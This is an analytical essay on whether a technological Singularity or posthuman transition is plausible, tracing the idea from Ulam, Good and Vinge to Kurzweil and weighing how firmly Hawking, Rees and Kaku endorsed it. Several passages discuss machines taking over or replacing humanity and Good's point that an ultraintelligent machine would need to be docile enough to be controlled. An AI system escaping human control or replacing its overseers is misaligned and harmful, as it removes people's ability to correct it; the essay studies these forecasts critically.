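# Whether a Singularity or posthuman transition is a plausible forecast, and what distinguished scientists have said about it

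## The forecast and the separate claims inside it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions of the forecast, a superintelligent machine causes this change, meaning one whose intellect greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. A related forecast is a posthuman transition, in which beings with far greater abilities replace present humans, or present humans turn into such beings. The successors might be machines, genetically altered people or a mixture.

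Writers who defend these forecasts often name famous scientists who supposedly share them, especially the physicist Stephen Hawking and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An endorsement here means a named person's public statement that someone cites to support a forecast. To judge an endorsement, readers first need to know what the person endorsed, which can be hard to establish because "Singularity" has had several meanings since 1958.

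### How the idea grew

The term "Singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, a friend who had done early work on the theory of computing. They discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives this one sentence, with no cause or date and no mention of smarter-than-human machines, and he leaves it unclear which of them chose the phrase. In mathematics, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value near an essential singularity, so knowing that you are close to that point does not tell you what value the function takes. Perhaps von Neumann meant only that the future had become impossible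 to predict. Ulam adds that von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly right, but that after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, which proved wrong.

The machines came in with the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
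2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It is a better designer than people are, so it could design a better machine than itself.
4. That machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats until human intelligence is far behind.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, at rising speed. The repetition follows fairly easily from the definition, but the rising speed does not. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors over repeated rounds, can be fast or slow. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits inside four years. If each round instead takes twice as long as the one before, the machines keep getting better but progress slows.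 Good writes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but he offers no argument about how long the rounds would take.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be poor value, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, though he gave no calculation for this estimate. He was also less optimistic than people who quote him tend to be. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell us how to control it, and he mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

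In his conclusions, which he labels as mainly his own opinions, Good calls it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but he also expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, trained partly by reinforcement, which describes AI sixty years later fairly well. A forecaster can therefore be right about the kind of machine and wrong by decades about the date.

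Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the Singularity its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. The paper predicts that humans will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly after. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific date range, which has not yet ended: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

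Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He argued by analogy that the transition would be fast. Natural selection works through trials in the real world, whereas humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these experiments faster still would bring another jump of that size. He also argued that if the transition is possible, it is certain, because every advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that banning one only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This last argument is about politics, so a reader can doubt it and still accept everything he writes about computers.

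Vinge described what he would expect to see if his forecast were wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. In that case, or if machine minds are impossible for some deeper reason, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. He also notes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not the superhuman intellect that Vinge considers the essence of the Singularity. Vinge's reading therefore counts against listing von Neumann as an early believer in a machine-made Singularity.

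The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he traces the 2029 forecast to 1999 and to a chart of computing power per dollar. By his figures, computing power per dollar has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939 and has not levelled off. But this trend can only predict when hardware will reach a given price and power. Using it to predict when AI will reach human level also requires assuming that ability keeps pace with computing power.

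Kurzweil's two dates are more fixed than his descriptions of what will happen on them. In a 2024 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, his forecast for 2029 was that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and cannot reliably tell the computer from a person. That is a narrower achievement than matching human intelligence. He was also "sticking with" 2045. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* describes a lecture in which he predicted that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will have expanded a millionfold. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he calls 2045 the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is not obviously the same event.

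By 2026 people were using the word even more loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is roughly the start of recursive self-improvement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Semafor in May that he interprets it to mean "the era that we're in". Someone who uses the word this way can announce the Singularity without predicting that anything will happen to humanity.

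### Five claims

It helps to drop the word for a while and list what people might be agreeing to:

1. Smarter-than-human minds are physically possible.
2. Such minds will exist some day.
3. They will exist by a given date.
4. The change will be fast.
5. The change will replace humans or transform them.

An engineer who thinks as Bowden did grants that a brain is matter obeying physical law, and that some other arrangement of matter could think better. But she believes nobody will ever pay to build such a mind, because cheap single-purpose machines will always be the better purchase. She therefore denies that smarter-than-human minds will exist by 2045 or any other date, and she expects neither a sudden change nor successors to humanity. She may be wrong about the economics, but her views are consistent. If an interviewer asks her only whether superhuman intelligence is possible, she will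 say yes, and someone could then list her among scientists who take the Singularity seriously.

Real people usually hold views somewhere in between. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that AI may have made a lot of progress on some dimensions of intelligence, but he doubts that there will be a "single magic moment" and rules one out for this decade. These views are compatible with smarter machines existing eventually. Even transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities, disagree about the forecast. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) reports that some think a singularity is likely, while others expect that progress in AI will never bring very sudden and dramatic change.

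A forecast of superhuman minds by 2045 assumes that such minds are possible, but their possibility is not enough to support the date. Claims that the change will be fast or that machines will replace humans also need their own arguments, since machines could arrive and improve slowly, or arrive quickly and stay as docile as Good hoped.

Confidence also falls with each added claim. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superhuman intelligence is possible and, if it is, 80% sure that it will exist some day. They then give even odds to each remaining claim, assuming the earlier ones are true: that it arrives by 2045, that the change is fast, and that the change replaces or transforms us. The chance that all five claims are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or a little under 10%. This person could honestly sign a statement that superhuman intelligence will probably exist while thinking the full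 forecast very unlikely.

### Different roads to a posthuman transition

In Good's scenario, people build an AI, and AI systems then take over the work of improving AI. Humans might or might not survive alongside them, but the argument doesn't require anyone's body or brain to change.

Mind uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Bostrom describes three steps. First, researchers would scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. They would then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of the different neuron types. Finally, they would run the whole structure on a powerful computer. Success would depend on microscopy and neuroscience, and in principle researchers could copy a brain without a theory of intelligence.

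Genetic enhancement is slower because changes to embryos take effect through births, and a human generation takes twenty years or more. It could hardly produce an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, but it could still lead to a posthuman transition. Bostrom lists genetic engineering, drugs, prosthetics and closer human-computer interfaces among technologies that already existed in 2005 or that he expected within decades. He thinks that together they could profoundly transform the human condition without superintelligence or uploading.

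Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with machines, with molecule-sized robots linking brains to computers in the 2030s. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprints the philosopher Susan Schneider's objection that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you. If she is right, the distinction between transforming humans and replacing them is less clear than enthusiasts for merging suppose.

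A scientist's support for one route to a posthuman transition should not be counted as support for another. For example, a geneticist who expects parents to choose their children's genes has not thereby endorsed the forecast of an intelligence explosion.

### How firmly someone says it

Two people can make the same claim and commit themselves to very different degrees. Firmness, the strength of the commitment, has four grades, and one invented sentence will do to show them:

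- Possible: "Machines could replace us."
- Conditional: "If machines learn to design their own successors, they will replace us."
- Eventual: "Machines will replace us one day."
- Dated: "Machines will replace us by 2100."

Each version of the claim is about replacement, but they differ in how much they commit the speaker to. Saying that replacement could happen commits the speaker to almost nothing. The conditional version says that replacement would follow if some condition were met, and leaves the listener to judge how likely the condition is. A listener who gives it one chance in five can conclude from this claim only that replacement is at least that likely. The eventual version is a real prediction, but we could never declare it false in any given year, because only the dated version has a deadline. Good's paper makes a conditional claim, that an ultraintelligent machine would lead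 to an intelligence explosion, and a dated one, that such a machine will more likely than not be built by a stated time.

A claim that includes a year may still be only about what is possible, as in "machines could replace us by 2100." It is easy to lose this distinction when paraphrasing. Bostrom writes that Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom himself have given reasons for "taking seriously the possibility" of human-level AI in the first half of this century. Shortening that to "Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom expect human-level AI by 2050" turns a claim about possibility into a prediction with a date.

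### The argument from distinguished scientists

The argument to be tested is that a Singularity or a posthuman transition is likely because distinguished scientists expect one, and what they expect is likely to happen.

This is not a silly way to reason. Most people who believe in black holes have nothing to go on except what physicists tell them, and they are right to believe it. But there the physicists are speaking about their own field, they largely agree, and they have observations to point to. Whether any of that holds for the Singularity is what the checks have to find out:

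1. What did each person say, about which of the claims, and how firmly? The names to look up are Hawking, then the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Michio Kaku, then Minsky, Moravec and Bostrom, and then the leading AI scientists of 2026.
2. Are the names a fair sample? One can assemble an impressive list for almost any opinion by leaving people out, so the missing scientists count too, and so do surveys of experts. The surveys mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do human work as well as people or better, and each survey words it differently.
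3. Were the speakers experts on the matter, and how did earlier dated forecasts turn out?
4. How far should the endorsements move a reader? The measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a scientist would endorse a true forecast 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and one endorsement turns even odds into three to two.
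5. How do the endorsements compare with the direct evidence, on whether AI can speed up its own improvement and on how far genetic enhancement and uploading have come? An expert's opinion is partly a summary of the evidence available at the time, and several of the most famous endorsements are decades old.

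## What Stephen Hawking said

Hawking discussed the future of intelligence for more than twenty years, in lectures, newspaper articles, interviews and his last book. People who cite him usually pick one sentence, but his statements describe two different transitions. In one, people redesign their own genes, and in the other, which he forecast less firmly, machines overtake people.

### Two lectures from the 1990s

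In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) told his audience that he would "speculate a little". He divided the history of life into phases according to how information passes between generations. For about three and a half billion years, it passed through DNA, which natural selection changed. In the last ten thousand years or so, people have also passed it on through language and writing, which is far quicker. By his estimate, the useful information in human DNA changes by about one bit a year, while new English-language books add around a hundred billion bits a year, most of it garbage. He thought a third phase was just beginning, in which people would rewrite their DNA.

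Hawking was more confident about some steps in his forecast for that phase than others. He was "sure" that during the next century people would discover how to modify intelligence, and instincts like aggression. Governments would pass laws against engineering humans, but some people would do it anyway. Unimproved humans would then be unable to compete, and "presumably" they would die out or become unimportant. That would leave a race of self-designing beings who improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate. Hawking gave a date for the genetic discovery but not for the replacement of present humans. He was more tentative still about machines, imagining self-copying ones that would travel between the stars and "could eventually" replace life based on DNA.

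Earlier in the lecture, he said that the exponential growth of knowledge over the last three hundred years could not continue for long. The limit he had in mind is the human brain, which evolved over hundreds of thousands of years. Someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library, so people have to specialise in narrower and narrower fields. If, for example, knowledge doubles every fifty years and one person can master a fixed amount of it, the share that one person can master falls to a sixty-fourth after three hundred years. This limit is compatible with the ever-increasing improvement he describes soon afterwards, because redesigned brains would raise it. Growth could slow until brains change and then speed up again.

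Hawking's two statements are consistent, but their consistency doesn't show that improvement would keep accelerating. He offered no argument for "ever-increasing". In the genetic case, later rounds might bring bigger improvements, but they could hardly come much faster because of the length of a human generation. He also allowed that the self-design phase might be unstable, and that life might destroy itself or reach a dead end.

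Hawking gave a slower forecast in *Science in the Next Millennium*, a White House lecture that Physics World's *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998) dates to 6 March 1998. He called it "likely" that people would be able to redesign human DNA completely within the next thousand years. He expected complexity to grow rapidly in both biology and electronics, but said that not much of this would happen in the next hundred years. He had already warned that he had some chance of being right about the coming century and that the rest would be "wild speculation", so most of the redesign falls in the part he considered speculative. This is just about compatible with what he said in 1996, since people might discover how to modify intelligence by 2100 and make little use of it until later.

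Hawking said computers were less complex than an earthworm's brain and showed no sign of intelligence. He thought that Moore's Law, by which computers double in speed and complexity every eighteen months, would probably hold until they were about as complex as a human brain. Intelligent computers could then "presumably" design better ones. This is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, though Good wrote "unquestionably" rather than "presumably".

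In 1980, Hawking gave even odds that physicists would find a complete unified theory within twenty years. In his 1998 White House lecture, he conceded that the theory seemed about as far away as before, and he gave the same odds for the next twenty years. Physicists had not found one when that period ended in 2018.

### Machines, from 2001 to 2017

In 2001 the German magazine Focus asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed humanity, robots with superior AI or a genetically engineered super race. He didn't pick one. Angelica (2001), *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, printed his original answer. He said genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because the effect of a change takes about eighteen years to see, whereas computers double their speed and memory every eighteen months. He saw "a real danger" that computers would develop intelligence and take over,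 and he wanted direct connections between brains and computers so that the machines would add to human intelligence. A month later, the Daily Telegraph printed the same answer almost word for word in Highfield (2001), *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. Calling a takeover a danger only claims that it's possible, which is the weakest grade of forecast, though "real" suggests that he didn't think it remote.

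Hawking's best-known statement on the Singularity itself is *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which he wrote with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article, published in the Independent in May 2014, was prompted by a Hollywood film about a superhuman computer. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". They applied that phrase to complacency about AI, not to building it. They also wrote that "an explosive transition is possible", citing Good for the mechanism and Vinge for the name, but gave no date for it.

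Four people signing one article is also weaker evidence than four people reaching the same view separately. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to a university notice about the article (Moss 2014). The article names that centre among the few institutes doing serious research on the danger. The article was meant to encourage more such research, and the danger only has to be possible to justify that. A person can sensibly fund research on a disaster that she thinks has one chance in twenty.

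In December 2014 a BBC reporter asked Hawking about the new version of the system he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. The first statement describes a possibility, and the second describes what would follow if someone built full AI. He didn't tell the BBC how likely anyone was to build it.

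The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* covers the same presentation and includes a sentence beginning "The risk is that" before the words about humans being unable to compete. In the same report, Hawking called a disaster to planet Earth "a near certainty" within the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. He was willing to use strong language about the future when he thought it justified, but he described machines taking over as a risk.

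The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less pessimistic than Hawking. Carpenter thought that researchers were a long way from having the computing power or algorithms for full AI, but he believed it would come in the next few decades, which was a firmer forecast of its timing than Hawking's.

Hawking once gave a timeframe for smarter-than-human machines. At the Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015, he said that computers "will overtake humans with AI" within the next hundred years, according to CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015). He added that people would then need to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with theirs. His prediction didn't include an intelligence explosion or the replacement of humanity.

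That autumn Hawking answered questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and that readers should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would, or wouldn't, arrive in their lifetime. This is compatible with his Zeitgeist remark, since a hundred years is longer than most readers could expect to live. He did expect human-level AI some day, since he wrote "when it eventually does occur". He again described the explosion conditionally. If an AI became better than humans at designing AI, it could improve itself without human help, and then "we may face an intelligence explosion" that leaves us further behind the machines than snails are behind us. Enthusiasts tend to remember the comparison with snails and overlook the "if" and the "may" in his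 claim.

His later statements follow the same pattern. Opening a research centre in October 2016, he said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity, and added, "We do not yet know which", according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. A year later he told the magazine Wired, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* also reports a prediction he made without hedging. Since people design computer viruses, Hawking said, someone will eventually design AI that improves and replicates itself, and it will be a new form of life that outperforms humans. This is probably his strongest claim about machines, though he still said only that AI "may" replace humanity.

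### The posthumous book

Hawking died in March 2018, and *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out that October. According to the publisher's note, the book draws on his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. It was in development when he died, and his colleagues, family and estate helped to complete it. Much of its material about the future is therefore old. The chapter on extraterrestrial life reuses the 1996 lecture, including "I am sure", with "the next century" changed to "this century". The chapter on survival reuses the White House lecture, including the remark that present computers are less complex than an earthworm's brain, although computers had improved enormously in the twenty years since.

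The chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, combines sentences from the four-author article, the Reddit answers and the BBC interview. It also repeats the Zeitgeist prediction in a weaker form, that if computers continue to obey Moore's Law, they are "likely" to overtake humans in intelligence within a hundred years. But the survival chapter says that Moore's Law has already begun to slow, and that not much will happen in either biology or electronics in the next hundred years. The book therefore gives two timescales, and I doubt they can be reconciled, because it collects texts from different decades.

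Feltman (2015) pointed out in *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA* that Hawking could type only a few words a minute, so this kind of reuse is understandable. Because of it, though, the book and the earlier statements should count as one statement.

In these texts, Hawking used "sure" and "likely" for the genetic transition, but mostly "could", "may" and "danger" for the machine transition. The exceptions are his Zeitgeist and Wired remarks, both about machines that outperform people. He never gave a date by which either kind of successor would replace humanity.

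### How warnings became predictions

Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015) reports the Zeitgeist talk and quotes his remarks about computers overtaking humans and the need to align their goals with ours. Hawking was talking about computers surpassing us in intelligence, but the headline is about robots taking power. Silicon UK also turned his "within the next 100 years" into a countdown, with humanity having "just 100 years left". His advice about goals makes sense only if people can still influence what happens, which the headline rules out.

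Reports of Hawking's Wired interview also overstated what he said. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, told Fortune's readers that Hawking "thinks that one day robots will actually replace humanity completely", when he had said he feared it may happen. Four days later, Detrick (2017) repeated the stronger claim in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, which opens with Hawking telling a conference in Lisbon, "We just don't know."

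Reporters sometimes changed what Hawking said as well as how firmly he said it. After the Focus interview, Paton Walsh (2001) wrote in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* that he recommended genetic modification to keep ahead of computers, but the measure he had proposed as urgent was connecting computers to brains. Paton Walsh also wrote that computers double their performance every month, instead of every eighteen months. Angelica blamed translation from English into German and back.

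The 2018 book brought more press coverage. In *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, De Haldevang (2018) reported that Hawking's "last writings" predict a takeover by superhumans, though Hawking had delivered that passage in a 1996 lecture. In *'Self-Designed Evolution.' Stephen Hawking Feared the Rise of Genetically Modified Superhumans*, Reisinger (2018) wrote that people might create humans who are "extremely intelligent or even aggressive". But in the lecture, Hawking had called inherited aggression a danger to the whole human race and wanted people to become "better natured". The reviewer Michael Brooks, quoted in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018), more accurately described the book's observations about AI as "curiously prosaic".

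The BBC kept "could" in its headline and in most of its article, but some outlets dropped it. Anyone who collects endorsements from headlines will therefore think Hawking was more confident than he was in the interviews.

### The argument from physical law

Hawking also gave a reason for taking superhuman machines seriously. In an article with three co-authors, he wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being organised to perform more advanced computations than the particles in human brains do. Earlier, at the White House, he had made the argument in terms of chemistry, saying that if complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, equally complicated electronic circuits can make computers act intelligently.

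This is a good argument for the claim that smarter-than-human minds are physically possible. Brains exist, so matter can think. They evolved under constraints that a machine need not share, such as limited memory and slow biochemical processing. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the human brain were the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. One can still reject the argument by denying that thinking is a kind of computation, but one must then explain what the particles in a brain do that no machine could.

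The 2018 book adds a weaker version of the argument about particles. Hawking saw no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and he believed evolution implies that there can be no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's. But small changes can add up to a qualitative difference, and Hawking himself compared the arrival of human language to the development of DNA. The argument about particles is stronger without the earthworm comparison, because a human brain is an arrangement of particles however much it differs from a worm's.

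Even if superhuman AI is physically possible, people might not find a way to build it or be willing to pay for it. Hawking described practical obstacles of this kind in his White House lecture, when he discussed particle accelerators that could probe the smallest lengths in physics. He said they would have to be larger than the solar system and were "not likely to be approved in the present financial climate". Superhuman AI may be far easier to build than such an accelerator, but we have to learn that from engineering and economics.

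The argument also doesn't establish how far machines could surpass us, and it is consistent with a small margin or one larger than our own lead over snails. Hawking and his three co-authors wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which is a much stronger claim than that no physical law prevents machines from surpassing the human brain. Physics does impose limits, and Hawking liked to point out that nothing travels faster than light and that the Earth would glow red hot by 2600 if electricity use kept growing exponentially.

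Hawking's argument also isn't evidence about speed. The article relies on Good's argument to get from possible machines to an explosive transition, and that argument doesn't settle how long each round of improvement would take. Someone who is 95% sure that superhuman minds are possible, and who gives the other four claims the odds used earlier, would give the full forecast a 9.5% chance. If Hawking's argument made her certain that such minds are possible, the chance would rise to 10%.

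## What Martin Rees and Michio Kaku said

The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, expects machines or other posthumans to surpass us eventually, and he has said so more firmly than Hawking did. But he doesn't believe in the Singularity. These views are compatible because Rees is thinking in centuries and then in billions of years, while Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045. It is harder to tell what the physicist Michio Kaku himself expects, since many of the predictions in his books come from other scientists he interviewed.

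### What Rees changed his mind about

In 2008 the website Edge asked scientists what they had changed their minds about. In *We Should Take the 'Posthuman' Era Seriously*, Rees (2008) answered that he used to consider thoughts about posthumans irrelevant to practical discussions and "best left to speculative academics and cosmologists". He had changed his mind about whether planners should care about posthumans, rather than been converted from scepticism by evidence.

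His reason was that some present decisions have very long-term effects. Fossil fuels burnt in the next fifty years could cause the sea to rise for a millennium or more, and governments require sites for radioactive waste to be secure for ten thousand years. He argued that planners who look that far ahead should remember that the people who live with the results may not be like us.

Rees's forecast in this answer is cautious. He wrote that the posthuman era "may be only centuries away" and that experts dispute how fast the change could happen. He was much surer about the distant future, writing that any creatures who see the Sun die six billion years from now won't be human. He mostly mentioned changes that people make to themselves as causes, such as new drugs and perhaps brain implants, and did not mention superintelligent machines.

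### Brains, silicon and time

In his second Edge essay, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), Rees argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and that ours may already be close to those limits. He says silicon computers don't have these limits, so they could develop as dramatically as life did between single-celled organisms and humans. The Earth also has billions of years ahead of it. He concludes that the thinking of machines will "utterly" swamp that of human-type brains, and that human thought will have been a brief precursor.

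The claim about brains is fairly safe, because a brain has to fit inside a body that can carry and feed it. Computers escape those limits but have others, because they use energy, give off heat, and can't send signals faster than light. In *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture at the University of Bath about two years later, Rees said that "fewer limits" constrain electronic computers, which is easier to defend than saying there are none. His conclusion only requires the limits on machines to be well above the limits on brains.

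Rees's argument depends heavily on the length of time ahead and doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of machine ability grows by only 1% a year. By 2100 it will have roughly doubled, which might not be enough to surpass people at everything. After a thousand years it will have grown about 21,000-fold. Over billions of years, even very slow progress would be enough if it continued.

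But progress might not continue. Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, gives two examples of technologies that stalled. Fifty years earlier, people might have expected everyone to be flying at supersonic speeds by 2017, but there was no economic pressure for it. Governments paid to send astronauts to the Moon and then lost interest. He thinks AI is different because it has attracted large commercial sponsors, whereas in earlier booms only a few academics worked on it. That is a good reason to expect investment for some decades, but it is weak evidence about the next thousand years.

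Rees's confidence about the far future also depends on humanity surviving long enough. He has spent much of his later career on this problem, and helped found the Cambridge centre on whose advisory board Hawking sat. In a speech in October 2022 (*Martin Rees wants you to be an evangelist for new technology*), he said that this century could start the transition from biological to artificial intelligence, but that biological, cyber or environmental catastrophes could "foreclose all this potential".

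### The direction of travel and its rate

In the 2015 essay, Rees wrote that disagreements about advanced AI are about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He meant that people agree machines will surpass more and more human abilities, or enhance them by joining with our bodies, but disagree about how long this will take. He noted that the cautious think in centuries rather than decades.

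Rees says "few doubt" that machines will overtake more of our abilities, but people agree on this partly because he describes it so loosely. Machines already surpass people at arithmetic and chess, and someone can expect that list to grow without expecting it ever to cover everything. Agreement on this point therefore doesn't show that few people doubt his conclusion that machines will swamp human thought.

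Even if everyone accepted the whole forecast, we would learn very little from it about this century. Rees says that technology needs less than a millionth of the time ahead. A millionth of six billion years is 6,000 years, so his statement would be true whether machines overtook us in 2045 or in the year 8000. On that scale, Kurzweil and a strong sceptic barely differ about timing.

A reader can be 90% sure that machines will surpass people one day and still think it unlikely to happen by 2100. If she spreads that 90% evenly over the next 300 years, the chance is about 22% by 2100 and about 6% by 2045. If she spreads it over a thousand years, the chance by 2100 falls to about 7%.

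Spreading the probability evenly over time is crude. Someone impressed by recent AI might put far more of it in the next few decades, and might be right to, but their reason would be the evidence about recent AI, which isn't part of Rees's argument about brains and silicon. A Singularity this century also requires the change to be fast once it begins. Machines could surpass us by 2100 without one, after seventy years of steady progress that people followed quite well.

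His own dates have stayed within a few centuries:

- Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), an article by Rees, has the earliest of them. He wrote that it "may be only one or two more centuries" before inorganic intelligence overtakes or transcends humans.
- In the 2017 talk, he said the world was "almost certainly" heading towards posthumans, who would more likely be electronic than genetically engineered. For timing, he reported that some people say within a century and others a few hundred years.
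- In the Bath lecture, he said that human-level AI might take decades or centuries.

These statements express confidence about what will happen but leave the timing open. In the 2017 talk, Rees recalled a panel discussion where someone asked him and the physicist Andrei Linde how much they would bet on the existence of many universes. On a scale from his goldfish to his dog to his life, Rees said he was "nearly at the dog level". He didn't rate the posthuman world on this scale, but "almost certainly" suggests he would put it at the dog level or higher.

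He did become slightly more open to strong AI arriving this century. In a Harvard lecture, *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) said that autonomous robots would probably transform society before 2100 but might be "idiot savants" without the full range of human abilities. In the Bath lecture, given after DeepMind's program had beaten a world champion at Go, he said it was not yet clear whether such robots would be idiot savants or superhuman.

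### Settlers on Mars

In the 2017 talk, Rees concluded that the posthuman era would "probably" start with pioneers on Mars. He suspected that people on Earth would want to restrict genetic modification and the joining of bodies with machines, for reasons of ethics and prudence, but the pioneers would be beyond the reach of regulators. They would also be badly adapted to a hostile planet, so they would have a much stronger reason to redesign themselves or their children. They might use genetic modification, implants and perhaps mind uploading.

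Rees expects few people to settle in space. In the Harvard lecture, he said that groups of pioneers "may have established" bases by 2100. He called the idea of escaping Earth's problems in space a dangerous delusion, since even the top of Everest is milder than Mars. He imagines the settlers as adventurers who accept high risks and perhaps one-way tickets.

Rees's forecast of a new species became firmer during a single interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018). He first said that a new species "may emerge" from the pioneers within two or three centuries, which he called "quite possible". Shortly afterwards, he said that beings very different from humans were only one, two or three centuries away, and added, "I think this will happen". This is the closest he comes to a dated prediction. About a year earlier, in *Robots in 2050 and Beyond*,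 a speech at London's Science Museum, he had said only that this "may" happen.

The scenario has problems. Rees argues elsewhere in the 2017 talk that nobody can enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, any more than they can enforce drug or tax laws, and that someone somewhere will do whatever can be done. If so, people could start redesigning themselves on Earth, as Hawking expected, and Mars would lose much of its advantage. A small base would also need laboratories, doctors and children before it could produce a new species. It would probably depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, which would give regulators there considerable influence over it.

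It is also unclear whether the scenario counts as a transition for humanity as a whole. In an undated video clip from the Academy of Achievement, Rees says it is more plausible that "here on Earth, we will continue as humans", while life elsewhere evolves by its own design. Posthumans would then exist alongside us without replacing us. Anyone who cites Rees as expecting the end of humanity ignores this version, which he seems to find quite attractive.

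### Why aliens would probably be machines

In the Nautilus article, Rees applies the same reasoning to other planets. He supposes that life began on many of them and that on some it followed a path like ours. Life existed on Earth for about four billion years before technology appeared, and organic beings may control that technology for only a few thousand years before machines take over and last for billions. Other planets are unlikely to be at the same stage as Earth. On a younger planet, we would see no sign of technology. Life on a planet around an older star might have had a billion-year head start, so its organic period would probably be over. He concludes that any alien intelligence we detect is far more likely to be inorganic than organic.

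This is a rather good argument about what a search for aliens would find. But it can't support the forecast for Earth, because it uses that forecast as a premise, and nobody has found any aliens to check it against.

Most detectable aliens could be machines even if civilisations like ours rarely produced machine successors. In a group of 100 civilisations, 99 might last 10,000 years each and leave nothing behind, while one produces machines that last a billion years. The 99 would be detectable for about a million years in total and the machines for a thousand times as long, so almost any detection would be of machines. Someone who accepts that most detectable aliens are machines can therefore still think humans are unlikely to build successors.

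### Rees on Kurzweil

In the Harvard lecture, Rees called Kurzweil "the leading evangelist" for the Singularity. He described Kurzweil's hope that humans would merge with computers and his plan to have his body frozen in case this didn't happen in his lifetime. Rees once told a group of cryonics enthusiasts that he would rather end his days in an English churchyard than a Californian refrigerator, and they called him a "deathist". Later in the lecture, he said of all these speculations that nobody knows where the boundary lies between what may happen and what will remain science fiction.

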